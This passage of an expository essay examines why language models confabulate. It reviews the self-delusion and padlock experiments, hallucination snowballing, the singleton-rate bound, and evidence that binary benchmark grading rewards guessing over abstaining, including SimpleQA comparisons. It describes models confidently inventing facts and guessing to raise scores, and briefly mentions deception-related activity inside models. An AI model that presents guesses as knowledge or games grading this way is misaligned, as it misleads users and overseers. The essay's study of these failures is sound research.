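Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues call this error auto-suggestive delusion and give an example with a language model. Someone asks the model who wrote a research paper. The model has no good information and guesses "Maxwell", which becomes part of the text it must continue. In the training data, text that named an author usually came from someone who had seen the paper, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author and adds claims that fit that answer.

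*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) tested whether further training removes the error, using a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The padlock opened when all the switches matched a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, while the last five changed. The experts in the training data always knew the whole code and never made a wrong move. A small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on their games could learn the first ten digits but had to guess the rest. It also learned that when an expert stops flipping switches, the padlock opens.

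When this model played the game itself, it predicted success far too often. Douglas and colleagues measured the gap between its predictions and the true outcomes at 1.39, where zero is a perfect match. They then trained the model further on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. The gap fell to 0.18, but the share of games in which it found the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

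Those two results show that self-delusion and ignorance are different problems. The retrained model had become much better at predicting whether its attempt had worked, but it still had no access to the last five digits, so it guessed them about as badly as before. A language model retrained in the same way might stop treating its own "Maxwell" as evidence but still name the wrong author in the first place.

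The fix depended on the labels. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes onto the web and into later training data without them, the new training will only confirm the model's errors. The padlock experiment was also far simpler than a chatbot, with a three-layer network and a game that had a definite end. The researchers left tests on full-scale language models to later work, but they suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have a similar effect, since it also trains a model on its own outputs.

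### Errors that snowball

Evidence from real chatbots came a year earlier. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-4 whether 9,677 is a prime number. It is, but GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). In a separate conversation, the same model correctly said that 13 does not divide 9,677, so it could reject the false claim it had used to support its first answer.

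They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions to see how common this was. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the rest asked whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong. When the researchers asked each model about its own false supporting claims in new conversations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

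Both models gave a yes or no as their first word more than 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues argue that a transformer can't test whether a large number is prime in the single step it takes to produce one word, so the opening answer was often a guess. The guess then became part of the text, and the model had to write an explanation that agreed with it. The first error was a reasoning mistake, which does not count as confabulation under the definition used here, but the invented factors and senators that followed were confabulations.

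The error rates are a poor measure of what the models could do. Within each set of questions, on prime numbers, senators and flights, the right answer was always the same, so a model that leaned towards the wrong answer could get the whole set wrong. The rejection rates have a similar weakness. The correct verdict on a false claim was always no, so a model that leaned towards no would have looked better at spotting its errors than it was.

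Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. When the steps contained a mistake, the models usually still built on it. On the flight questions, ChatGPT could reject the false claims behind 89% of its remaining errors, and GPT-4 could reject those behind 95%.

Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause is exposure bias. During pretraining, a model always predicts the next word of text that somebody else wrote. In use, it continues its own output. Once that output contains a mistake, the model is working from text unlike its training data, which makes another mistake more likely. Self-delusion is similar but needs a different remedy. Predicting perfectly in every situation, including unfamiliar ones, would eliminate exposure bias but not self-delusion, because the model would still be right to predict that whoever wrote "Maxwell"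 had seen the paper.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a third explanation, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens an association the model learned in training between sequences of words. For example, a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" a more likely continuation. This explanation doesn't require the model to infer what a writer knew. All three accounts predict that a false claim will lead to others and that starting a new conversation will stop this, so the snowball experiment can't be used to tell which account is right.

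These results are about models from 2023. Zhang and colleagues saw GPT-4 take back an answer in a few cases, and they suggested training on examples where a wrong solution is followed by an apology and a correct one. Later reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working before they answer, so they don't have to commit to an answer in the first word, and they often go back on a step partway through. A model that always treated its earlier words as an expert's would be unlikely to do that. But going back works best when the model can redo the step, as it can when multiplying 13 by 745. It can't check a birthday it invented by writing more.

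### The claim that knowledge needs action

Several researchers draw a much wider conclusion from how language models learn. They hold that a system can know things about the world only if it acts in it and finds out when it is wrong.

One version comes from active inference, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. *Active inference goes to school* describes the brain as constantly predicting what its senses will report. A mismatch produces an error signal, and the animal responds by revising the prediction or by acting. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), including Friston, compare this with generative AI. They argue that a living thing must model how its actions will affect its senses, so each action tests the model. Generative AI, they say, learns passively and never runs such tests, which they consider essential to genuine understanding.

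The developmental psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) make a related argument in *Imitation versus Innovation*, which compares language models with children. They distinguish passing on what others have said, true or not, from finding out what is true. They class language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies for passing things on. They tested this by asking people and models how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. The options included a coffee lid, which goes with coffee but doesn't help, and a plant pot, which does. Across problems like this, children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85% of the time and adults 96%. The language models of the time did much worse, often choosing the object that merely went with the missing tool.

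In their other study, children played with a virtual machine that lit up when certain blocks were on it, and even four-year-olds worked out which ones. The researchers then described the children's observations in words to several language models, which struggled to draw the right conclusions. Yiu and colleagues take this as a sign that such discoveries may need contact with the world. But the models already had the results of the children's experiments, so at that point they lacked the ability to reason from the evidence. They were also early models, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

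The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan starts from how people use words like "know" and "believe". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he points out that people who disagree about a fact can go and look, consult a book or ask someone who knows. A language model on its own can contain knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but it cannot check its sentences against anything outside them. A follow-up note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), gives the example that a person can walk over to a pot to see whether it is full of water, then report back. Shanahan does not claim that language models could never have beliefs. He thinks people can use the word with less caution as systems gain vision, tools and bodies.

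People also put a good deal of work into keeping their texts true. Editors query doubtful claims, and scientists repeat each other's experiments. Like the office workers' diaries, much of this work leaves no trace in the finished text.

### How far the mathematics supports the wider claim

The model in the prize-or-frog example can avoid self-delusion by no longer counting its own choice as evidence. It needs no body or senses to do this, and it doesn't have to open a box. It gains no information, but its prediction of 1/2 is accurate. The result therefore doesn't prove that language models need contact with the world.

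The slot machine example supports the same conclusion. The program that conditioned on its choices grew more certain of a bad machine, even though it acted in every round and saw every result. Feedback helps only if the program can tell which part of its history came from itself. The padlock experiment shows that feedback during training can teach a model that distinction. This makes such feedback one remedy for self-delusion, but it doesn't show that lack of feedback is the underlying cause.

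A speaker also doesn't need to have checked a fact to state it correctly. A model that names Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon is right because others checked and wrote down the answer. The editors' and scientists' corrections reach it the same way. Repeating what others recorded preserves truth quite well when the record is good and the model has learned it. Shanahan's pot is different, because no existing text could settle whether it is full now. But a system that can't see the pot could say so, so something besides its lack of access must explain why it answers without knowing.

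Self-delusion has the same limit. It explains why a model would stand by a false statement and add to it, which fits the snowball results, but it explains much less about where the first false statement comes from. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai in separate attempts, so no earlier reply could have misled it. Self-delusion may explain more of the invented dissertations, since each answer had several parts. Once a model has written the wrong university, it may choose a year and a title to match. Starting a new conversation would remove the wrong university, but the model would then have to guess again.

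## The view that rare facts cannot be learned reliably from any record

Self-delusion begins with a wrong guess. On the rare-facts view, we should expect such guesses from any program that fits an incomplete record of facts that follow no pattern. Kalai and Vempala proved a version of this in 2024, and Kalai and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They assume that the training text contains no errors, so falsehoods in real text would probably lead to more wrong guesses.

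### Sorting statements and writing them

The argument starts from a task that is easier than writing, called Is-It-Valid. A program must classify a statement, such as "Colin Merivale's birthday is 29 August", as valid or as an error. Half of the statements come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can do this task because it gives every statement a probability, which can be used to separate likely statements from unlikely ones. If even the best classification leaves many mistakes, the model must also make many mistakes when it writes.

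To state this exactly, let $\mathcal V$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal E$ the set of plausible errors, with $|\mathcal V|$ and $|\mathcal E|$ the number of statements in each. As before, $p$ is the distribution of the training text and $\hat p$ is the model's approximation to it. The rule for sorting is to call a statement $x$ valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal E|$ and an error otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of test statements that this rule sorts wrongly, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model writes an error. Then for any model,

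$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta$$

The last term is $\delta = |\hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)|$, where $\mathcal A$ is the set of all statements above the threshold. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives those statements and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues give the same inequality in a revised version of the paper, which *Nature* published in 2026.

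Suppose the text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 500 of them. For each of the others, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. A learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, well above the threshold. For the other 500 people, each date has a probability of 1/365,000, just below it, so their true birthdays are misclassified as errors. These are half of the valid statements and a quarter of the whole test, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.25. The statements above the model's threshold have half of the total probability in both the model and the text, so $\delta$ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 49.7%, and the model's actual rate is 49.9%.

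The general proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. When the model sorts an error as valid, it gives that error a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$. The same error appears in the test with probability $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$, so the model's chance of writing it is at least twice what it adds to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$. The other kind of mistake is a true statement that falls below the threshold. If such statements make up a certain share of the training text, a model with a small $\delta$ must place about the same share of its own probability below the threshold. There are only $|\mathcal V|$ true statements, and each one below the threshold gets a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ and the rest of the probability below the threshold must go to errors.

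A large $\delta$ would make the inequality useless, and some models do have one. A program that only ever writes a single true sentence puts all its probability on that sentence, which may be a tiny part of the text. Pretraining works against this. Multiply the model's probability for every statement in $\mathcal A$ by a factor $s$, then rescale so that all the probabilities add up to 1 again. A short calculation gives the slope of the cross-entropy loss at $s = 1$:

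$$\left.\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal L(\hat p_s)\right|_{s=1} = \hat p(\mathcal A) - p(\mathcal A)$$

If the model gives these statements 60% of its probability but they make up 50% of the text, the slope is 0.1, so lowering $s$ slightly would reduce the loss. Once training has reached a minimum, no such adjustment can reduce the loss further, so $\delta$ is zero. This assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment.

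Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a measure of miscalibration, but it is a much weaker one than the usual comparison of confidence with accuracy. A model that has learned nothing and gives all statements equal probability has a $\delta$ of zero. An assistant that rightly answers "I don't know" to most questions has a large $\delta$, because the text it learned from mostly contains answers. That assistant could still predict very well which answers it would get right.

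### Facts that appear once

Getting an error rate from the inequality requires knowing how hard the sorting is. For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues estimate that difficulty with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953.

If a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, Turing's method estimates the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species at 20 in 100. Setting aside each butterfly in turn shows why, because only those 20 belong to a species that would be new to someone who had caught just the other 99.

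The same applies to training data if each example is a question with an answer. A question is a singleton if it appears exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", and the singleton rate $\text{sr}$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of examples, $N$. This rate estimates how often another example from the same source would have an answer that is not in the training data.

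Singletons matter because when many facts appear only once in the training text, many others don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those. If 20% of the examples in a set of obituaries give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the set, about 20% of the birthdays in the next obituaries will be missing from it. The singletons themselves needn't cause errors, since a program with a perfect memory would get them all right after one reading.

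The formal result covers what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, meaning that each question's correct answer is an independent random draw from a list of possible answers. Because training can't depend on answers that the data lack, one can imagine drawing those answers after training has finished. Whatever rule the model uses to sort statements about them, it will then be right only half the time on average. Doubling that misclassification rate, as the first inequality requires, gives back the full share of missing facts. With a probability of at least 99%,

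$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N}$$

where $m$ is the number of wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. The last term allows for bad luck in the sample.

Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates. If the singleton rate is 20% and $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum depends heavily on the number of examples.

| Training examples | Allowance for sampling | Minimum error rate |
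|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 points | none (the formula gives −71%) |
| 1 million | 11.8 points | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 1.5 points | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 0.2 points | 19.3% |

At 10,000 examples the result is uninformative, because the minimum error rate it gives is no higher than zero. The minimum becomes positive only with more than 300,000 examples. This is a weakness of the proof and doesn't mean that small models are safe.

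In the same theorem, Kalai and colleagues also prove an upper limit by constructing a learner with a $\delta$ of zero whose error rate is at most about 20.1% for 100 million examples. The learner memorizes every answer in the data. When a question has no recorded answer, it replies "I don't know" exactly as often as the writers did for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Like the model that learned from ten workers without diaries, it copies how often the writers admitted ignorance, so adding such admissions to the training text doesn't remove the problem.

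The theorem fits some familiar observations. Country capitals appear often in training text, so their singleton rate is about zero and therefore so is the minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong. The theorem fits invented references less well. Publications tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models became notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

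Their framework allows for that explanation because sorting can fail for reasons other than missing facts. They give the example of a trigram model, an old type of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". It must choose between "her" and "his" using only the words "out of", so it will be wrong at least half the time, however often both sentences appear in its data. In this theory, rare facts are one of several causes of error, and the singleton rate measures only that cause.

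### Experiments with controlled facts

The theorem is hard to check on a commercial model because outsiders can't count how often each fact occurs in its training data. Researchers have instead built small data sets in which they control the counts.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied how unevenly the records repeated. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

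The direction is as predicted, but the slope is half what the headline version of the bound might suggest. The result is still compatible with the bound, because the models also became more miscalibrated as singletons increased, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. A bigram model can also easily splice two films together, since the actor is no longer in its context when it generates the director. Miao and Kearns found that models with longer context memorized more and confabulated less on the same kind of data. Their results therefore reflect the limits of a simple model as well as the missing facts.

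They then fine-tuned four small transformers from the T5 and GPT-2 families on synthetic biographies, with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower rates again went with fewer false statements. They also tested the theory's other claim, that a model can escape the bound by becoming miscalibrated. For the last third of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. In the smallest T5 model, at a singleton rate of about 28%, the share of false statements in freely written biographies fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same after the repetition began, though it would have kept improving without it.

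This is a striking confirmation that calibration and confabulation pull against each other, but I would be wary of it as a remedy.

 

Miao and Kearns warn that part of the gain may come from keeping to familiar subjects, since repeating some biographies makes a model more likely to write those biographies. The theory also doesn't explain why the timing of the repetition mattered. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, repetition at the start of training reduced false statements by 8% to 10%, while repetition late in training increased them. The paper's two listed reviewers have the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not an independent test of the theory.

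For *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted a data set from *Physics of Language Models* (2023) that consists of short biographies of invented people with randomly chosen details. In the new version, each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and current city. They trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on these biographies and tested it on sentences with new wording, so that it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorized sentence.

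Learning went through three phases. The model first learned how common each answer was overall. With 100 equally likely degree subjects, for example, it gave each about 1%, the best possible prediction without any information about the person. Its performance then stayed at that level for a long time, and this plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. In the third phase, the model finally began to connect particular people with their details.

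During the wait, the model was developing the attention patterns that let it use a person's name when predicting a detail about them. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls which earlier words affect the next one. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a trained one, the wait disappeared. Making some people much more common in the data than others also shortened the wait, but the model then learned about the rare people more slowly. So real networks fall well short of the ideal learner in the theorem, which memorizes a fact after seeing it once. They can be wrong about facts that were in the data as well as facts that were not.

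Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who had never appeared in training. The best prediction for them is the even spread that the model learned in the first phase. But as soon as the model began to learn facts about the people in its data, it started to give confident wrong answers about the others. It was less confident about them than about people it had seen, though still much more confident than it should have been.

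The singleton bound doesn't predict this, because everyone in the training data appeared repeatedly, so the singleton rate was close to zero, and the strangers came from outside the population the data described. Pretraining pushes the model to match its training text, but no part of the loss depends on what the model outputs about people absent from that text. The theorem describes a model that is wrong because it has to pick one date from an accurate, even spread of probability. In this experiment the spread itself was wrong, which is a second and possibly worse source of confabulation.

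### Whether confabulation is inevitable

Several researchers make the much stronger claim that no language model could ever be free of these errors. Xu and colleagues argued this in 2024, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a framework with the same conclusion for any computable model, whatever its architecture or training.

The proof uses a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of all possible models and a numbered list of questions. The correct answer to the first question is defined to differ from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question is defined to differ from the second model's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

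The mathematics is valid, but it has little to do with birthdays. It requires a set of correct answers designed to defeat the models, and it doesn't establish how often people would ask the questions on which the models fail. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) shows that with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of an error can be made as small as one likes, even though errors remain somewhere among infinitely many inputs. Suppose people ask the first question half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and so on, halving at each step. A model that knows only the first 20 answers will be wrong less than once in a million questions. So if confabulation is common in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm. But the result doesn't guarantee that anyone could collect enough data, and it seems unlikely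 that they could for facts that people record once or never.

Other work describes a trade-off between validity and breadth. Kalai and colleagues cite Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) for the result that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to cover the full range of valid output. Suppose a program sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16 and must produce more of the same kind. The rule might be "even numbers" or "powers of two". If the program writes only powers of two, such as 32, its output is valid under both rules, but it will miss 6, 10 and most other valid numbers if the rule is "even numbers". If it writes 6, it will be wrong if the rule is "powers of two". *No Free Lunch*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, reaches the related conclusion that learning to avoid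 hallucination is statistically impossible from the training data alone.

Kalai and colleagues reply that confabulation is inevitable only for base models. Their small program with a database and a calculator never confabulates, because it declines to answer any question it can't look up. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts "I don't know" as a valid answer and allows a model to have a large $\delta$. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, declining barely lowers accuracy, because guesses are so rarely right.

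That bargain is available only to a model that can identify which facts it has learned. A database can do this because it stores every entry exactly, but a neural network has to compress its training data into a limited number of parameters. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) examines the best possible compression in a setting where a program with limited memory has to assign each statement a level of confidence that it is one of the facts the program was given. The optimal program gives every fact the same high confidence, and it gives some non-facts exactly that confidence too, rather than an intermediate level. No threshold can then separate these non-facts from the facts, because one strict enough to reject any of them would also reject all the facts.

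Programmers make a similar tradeoff when they use a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never misses a member but sometimes wrongly counts a non-member as one. Limited memory could also help explain the invented references, which are puzzling if only missing facts cause errors. Still, the result describes the best use of a fixed amount of memory, and real networks don't seem to behave quite that way. The model in Zucchet and colleagues' experiment was less confident about people it hadn't seen in training than about people it had, and Kang and colleagues trained a model to decline unfamiliar questions. These experiments suggest that partial abstention is quite achievable, even though limited memory makes perfect abstention hard.

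### What a richer record could change

The proof does not depend on the data being text. Kalai and colleagues say that their distribution may include multimodal inputs, and they add in the later version that images can also be turned into sequences of tokens. The proof also applies to any method of fitting a distribution, not just to predicting one word at a time, and they note that people also produce one word at a time when they speak. If a model learned from film, its training data would contain facts that appear once, such as the number plate of a passing car, and it would confabulate about the number plates it had never seen.

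Someone who blames text can accept all this and still question the word "arbitrary", because a fact is arbitrary only relative to the rest of the record. In the original data set in *Physics of Language Models*, most of each person's details are independent random draws, but the city where they work depends on their employer's headquarters. If the data include only names and cities, the city follows no pattern, but once employers are added, a model can infer the city, even for a person who was not in the training data.

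Images or sound might do the same for some facts that look arbitrary in text. The colour of a bus is hard to guess from its route number, but a model that has seen many pictures of a city's buses may learn that they are all red. The singleton bound would no longer apply to that fact, because its answer would no longer be a random draw. If many of the facts that models now invent are like the colour of the bus, text-only training deserves a good part of the blame, and the theorem is not evidence against this.

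Birthdays are a harder case for this reply. A dated photograph of someone blowing out candles would help a model learn that person's birthday in the same way as another sentence in an obituary, by adding a copy of the fact to the record. It wouldn't reveal a rule for working out other people's birthdays. The photograph would also add new arbitrary facts, such as the pattern on the tablecloth, so a larger and richer record can contain more singletons than the one it replaces.

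The theory leaves out the errors that the hidden-context view explains best. Kalai and colleagues judge a response only by its text and the question, and they note that this excludes cases where the truth depends on something the user had in mind. In one of their examples, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model takes the question to be about mobile phones. The office worker's meeting is another case, since no single time is correct for everyone who types "Our meeting tomorrow is at".

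## The view that training and grading reward guessing

Missing facts can explain why a base model invents a birthday, but developers could still teach it to reply "I don't know" during post-training. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has only partly worked because most of the tests developers use to judge their models give full marks for a lucky guess and nothing for admitting ignorance.

### Why guessing beats abstaining

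Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing therefore never scores worse than abstaining, and scores better on average whenever $p$ is above zero. On the 1,000 unknown birthdays, a model that picks dates at random would earn about three points and lose none for its roughly 997 errors.

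Kalai and colleagues prove this whatever the test-taker believes. They assume a finite list of possible answers, at least one of which the grader will accept. The test-taker must then give at least one answer a nonzero probability of being accepted, and that answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof doesn't depend on how the model got its information, so it applies equally to a model that learned from film or one that searches the web and finds nothing useful.

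The incentive to guess varies greatly between questions, however. A blind guess earns an average of 0.25 points on a multiple-choice question with four options but only about 0.003 points on a birthday, which would hardly show on a leaderboard. If rewarded guessing explains the invented birthdays, models must have learned to guess on questions where it raises their scores substantially, and the habit must have spread to questions where it barely helps.

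### How ten benchmarks grade "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams on academic subjects; SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts.

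The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a confabulation. Several of the other benchmarks also use language models as graders, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which may let a bluff earn credit.

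Human raters could also reward guessing if they prefer a date they can't check to "I don't know". GPT-4's calibration dropped after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with a preference for confident answers but could have other causes. The survey covered only benchmarks, not human raters.

Six of the ten benchmarks test mathematics, programming, reasoning or instruction following, where an error is usually a reasoning mistake or a failed attempt rather than an invented fact. The survey shows that binary grading was normal, but not that a model rewarded for attempting hard mathematics will then invent people's birthdays.

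Tests designed to catch confabulation already exist, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that adding more would help much. They contrast confabulation with the overuse of "Certainly" at the start of replies, which developers can fix with a single test because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's scores elsewhere. Abstaining lowers scores on nearly every major benchmark, so a model that improves on one confabulation test may fall behind on many other tests.

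Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure confabulation either. A model could answer every question wrongly, state 0% confidence each time and have a perfect calibration score.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The usual remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer lose $L$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right can then expect

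$$p - (1-p)L$$

points for giving it. This is above zero only if $p/(1-p) > L$. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence $t$, the test-setter chooses the penalty at which a model with $p = t$ would expect exactly zero:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

Consider an answer that the model holds at 30%.

| Confidence required ($t$) | Penalty ($L$) | Expected score at 30% | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
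| 0 | 0 | +0.30 | answer |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | +0.07 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | abstain |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | abstain |

The model should switch from answering to abstaining at a penalty of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

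Some exams for people deduct points for wrong answers, including India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and earlier versions of the American SAT. A test-setter can also encourage test-takers to abstain when unsure by scoring wrong answers 0 and giving $t$ points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a test-taker who expects to earn 0.30 by answering does better to abstain.

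### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's comparison of two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, shows how much binary grading can hide. Kalai and colleagues gave the first set of figures below in 2025. For the *Nature* paper, they reran the test in two ways, once without mentioning the scoring and once telling the models to make a best guess because only correct answers would count.

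| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 figures | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| 2025 figures | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| Rerun, scoring not mentioned | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| Rerun, scoring not mentioned | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Rerun, told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Rerun, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

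A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would have put o4-mini first in 2025, with 24% of questions answered correctly against 22% for the other model, although o4-mini made almost three times as many errors (75% against 26%). If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses $L$ points, the two models tie when $22 - 26L = 24 - 75L$, or at a penalty of about 0.04 points per error. Any larger penalty would have reversed the order.

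The rerun supports the argument better because it compares GPT-5-mini with itself. When told to guess, the model answered nearly all the questions it had previously declined. It got 5.8 percentage points more of the questions right and 55.9 points more wrong, so only about one in eleven of the additional answers was correct. GPT-5-mini also overtook the older o4-mini on accuracy when told to guess, so its low score without that instruction came from abstaining rather than from weaker knowledge of the material tested.

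### Stating the scoring in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks include the scoring rule in their prompts, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right. They want these rubrics added to the benchmarks that developers already care about, such as SWE-bench.

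They have two reasons for announcing the penalty. First, the right penalty depends on the use, since an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, and a model can't know which penalty applies unless the test states it. Second, if the penalty is unannounced, a cautious model does better on some tests and a bold one on others. If it is stated, a single model can do well on all of them by guessing when unsure if errors carry no penalty, and abstaining if the penalty is high.

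The researchers tested four leading models to see whether this would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. The model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and if not, it says "I don't know". The table shows the safeguard's effect when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are the published scores with no penalty minus those with a penalty of 1, so they may be off by a point.

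| Model | Right, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut errors in all four models, by two-thirds or more in three of them, but it also lowered accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have to reject it. When the researchers announced how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero.

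When errors carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the safeguard's final step, so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained. Accuracy then rose by one or two points. The change is reasonable when abstaining is pointless, but it makes this a different procedure from the one that had reduced errors. An unannounced penalty of 1 would also have favoured the original safeguard in all four models, which means that much of the benefit comes from having a penalty at all.

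Announcing the penalty changed behaviour even without the safeguard. Stating a penalty of 1, rather than applying it unannounced, raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18, but Gemini 3 Pro's only from 0.43 to 0.46. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use chatbots rarely state a confidence threshold. A model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and still guess in ordinary conversation.

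### Guessing without shame

In March 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a popular version of the incentive argument in his Astral Codex Ten post *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He dislikes the word "hallucination" because it makes the error seem alien, when most people have done something similar in an exam. At school he guessed on multiple-choice questions, but he never wrote "John Smith" when he didn't know who had negotiated the purchase of southern Arizona, even though it might have earned him a point once in 10,000 tries. He also imagines bluffing a whole essay in which Thomas Edison invents the cotton gin. He thinks embarrassment stops people from doing this, whereas a model has no shame to stop it.

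Alexander concludes that the real puzzle is why models ever decline to answer. In training, he writes, a correct guess earns a reward and a wrong one goes unpunished, so guessing is always the best strategy, and developers then use post-training to reduce it. (He also cites deception-related activity inside models as evidence that they know they are guessing.)

His account fits a binary test well but describes pretraining poorly, because the pretraining loss penalizes misplaced confidence. If a model didn't know someone's birthday and put 90% of its probability on a single date, its average loss would be about 8.2, compared with 5.9 if it spread its probability evenly across all dates.

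The comparison with a student also assumes that the model can tell a guess from something it knows. Alexander knew when he was guessing, but the incentive argument by itself doesn't show that a model has an equivalent of that knowledge.

### How often current models confabulate

SimpleQA makes models look worse than they are in everyday use. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, SimpleQA only includes questions that at least one model failed during screening. SimpleQA is also meant for models without web access, and Google's search summaries, which can draw on web pages, do much better.

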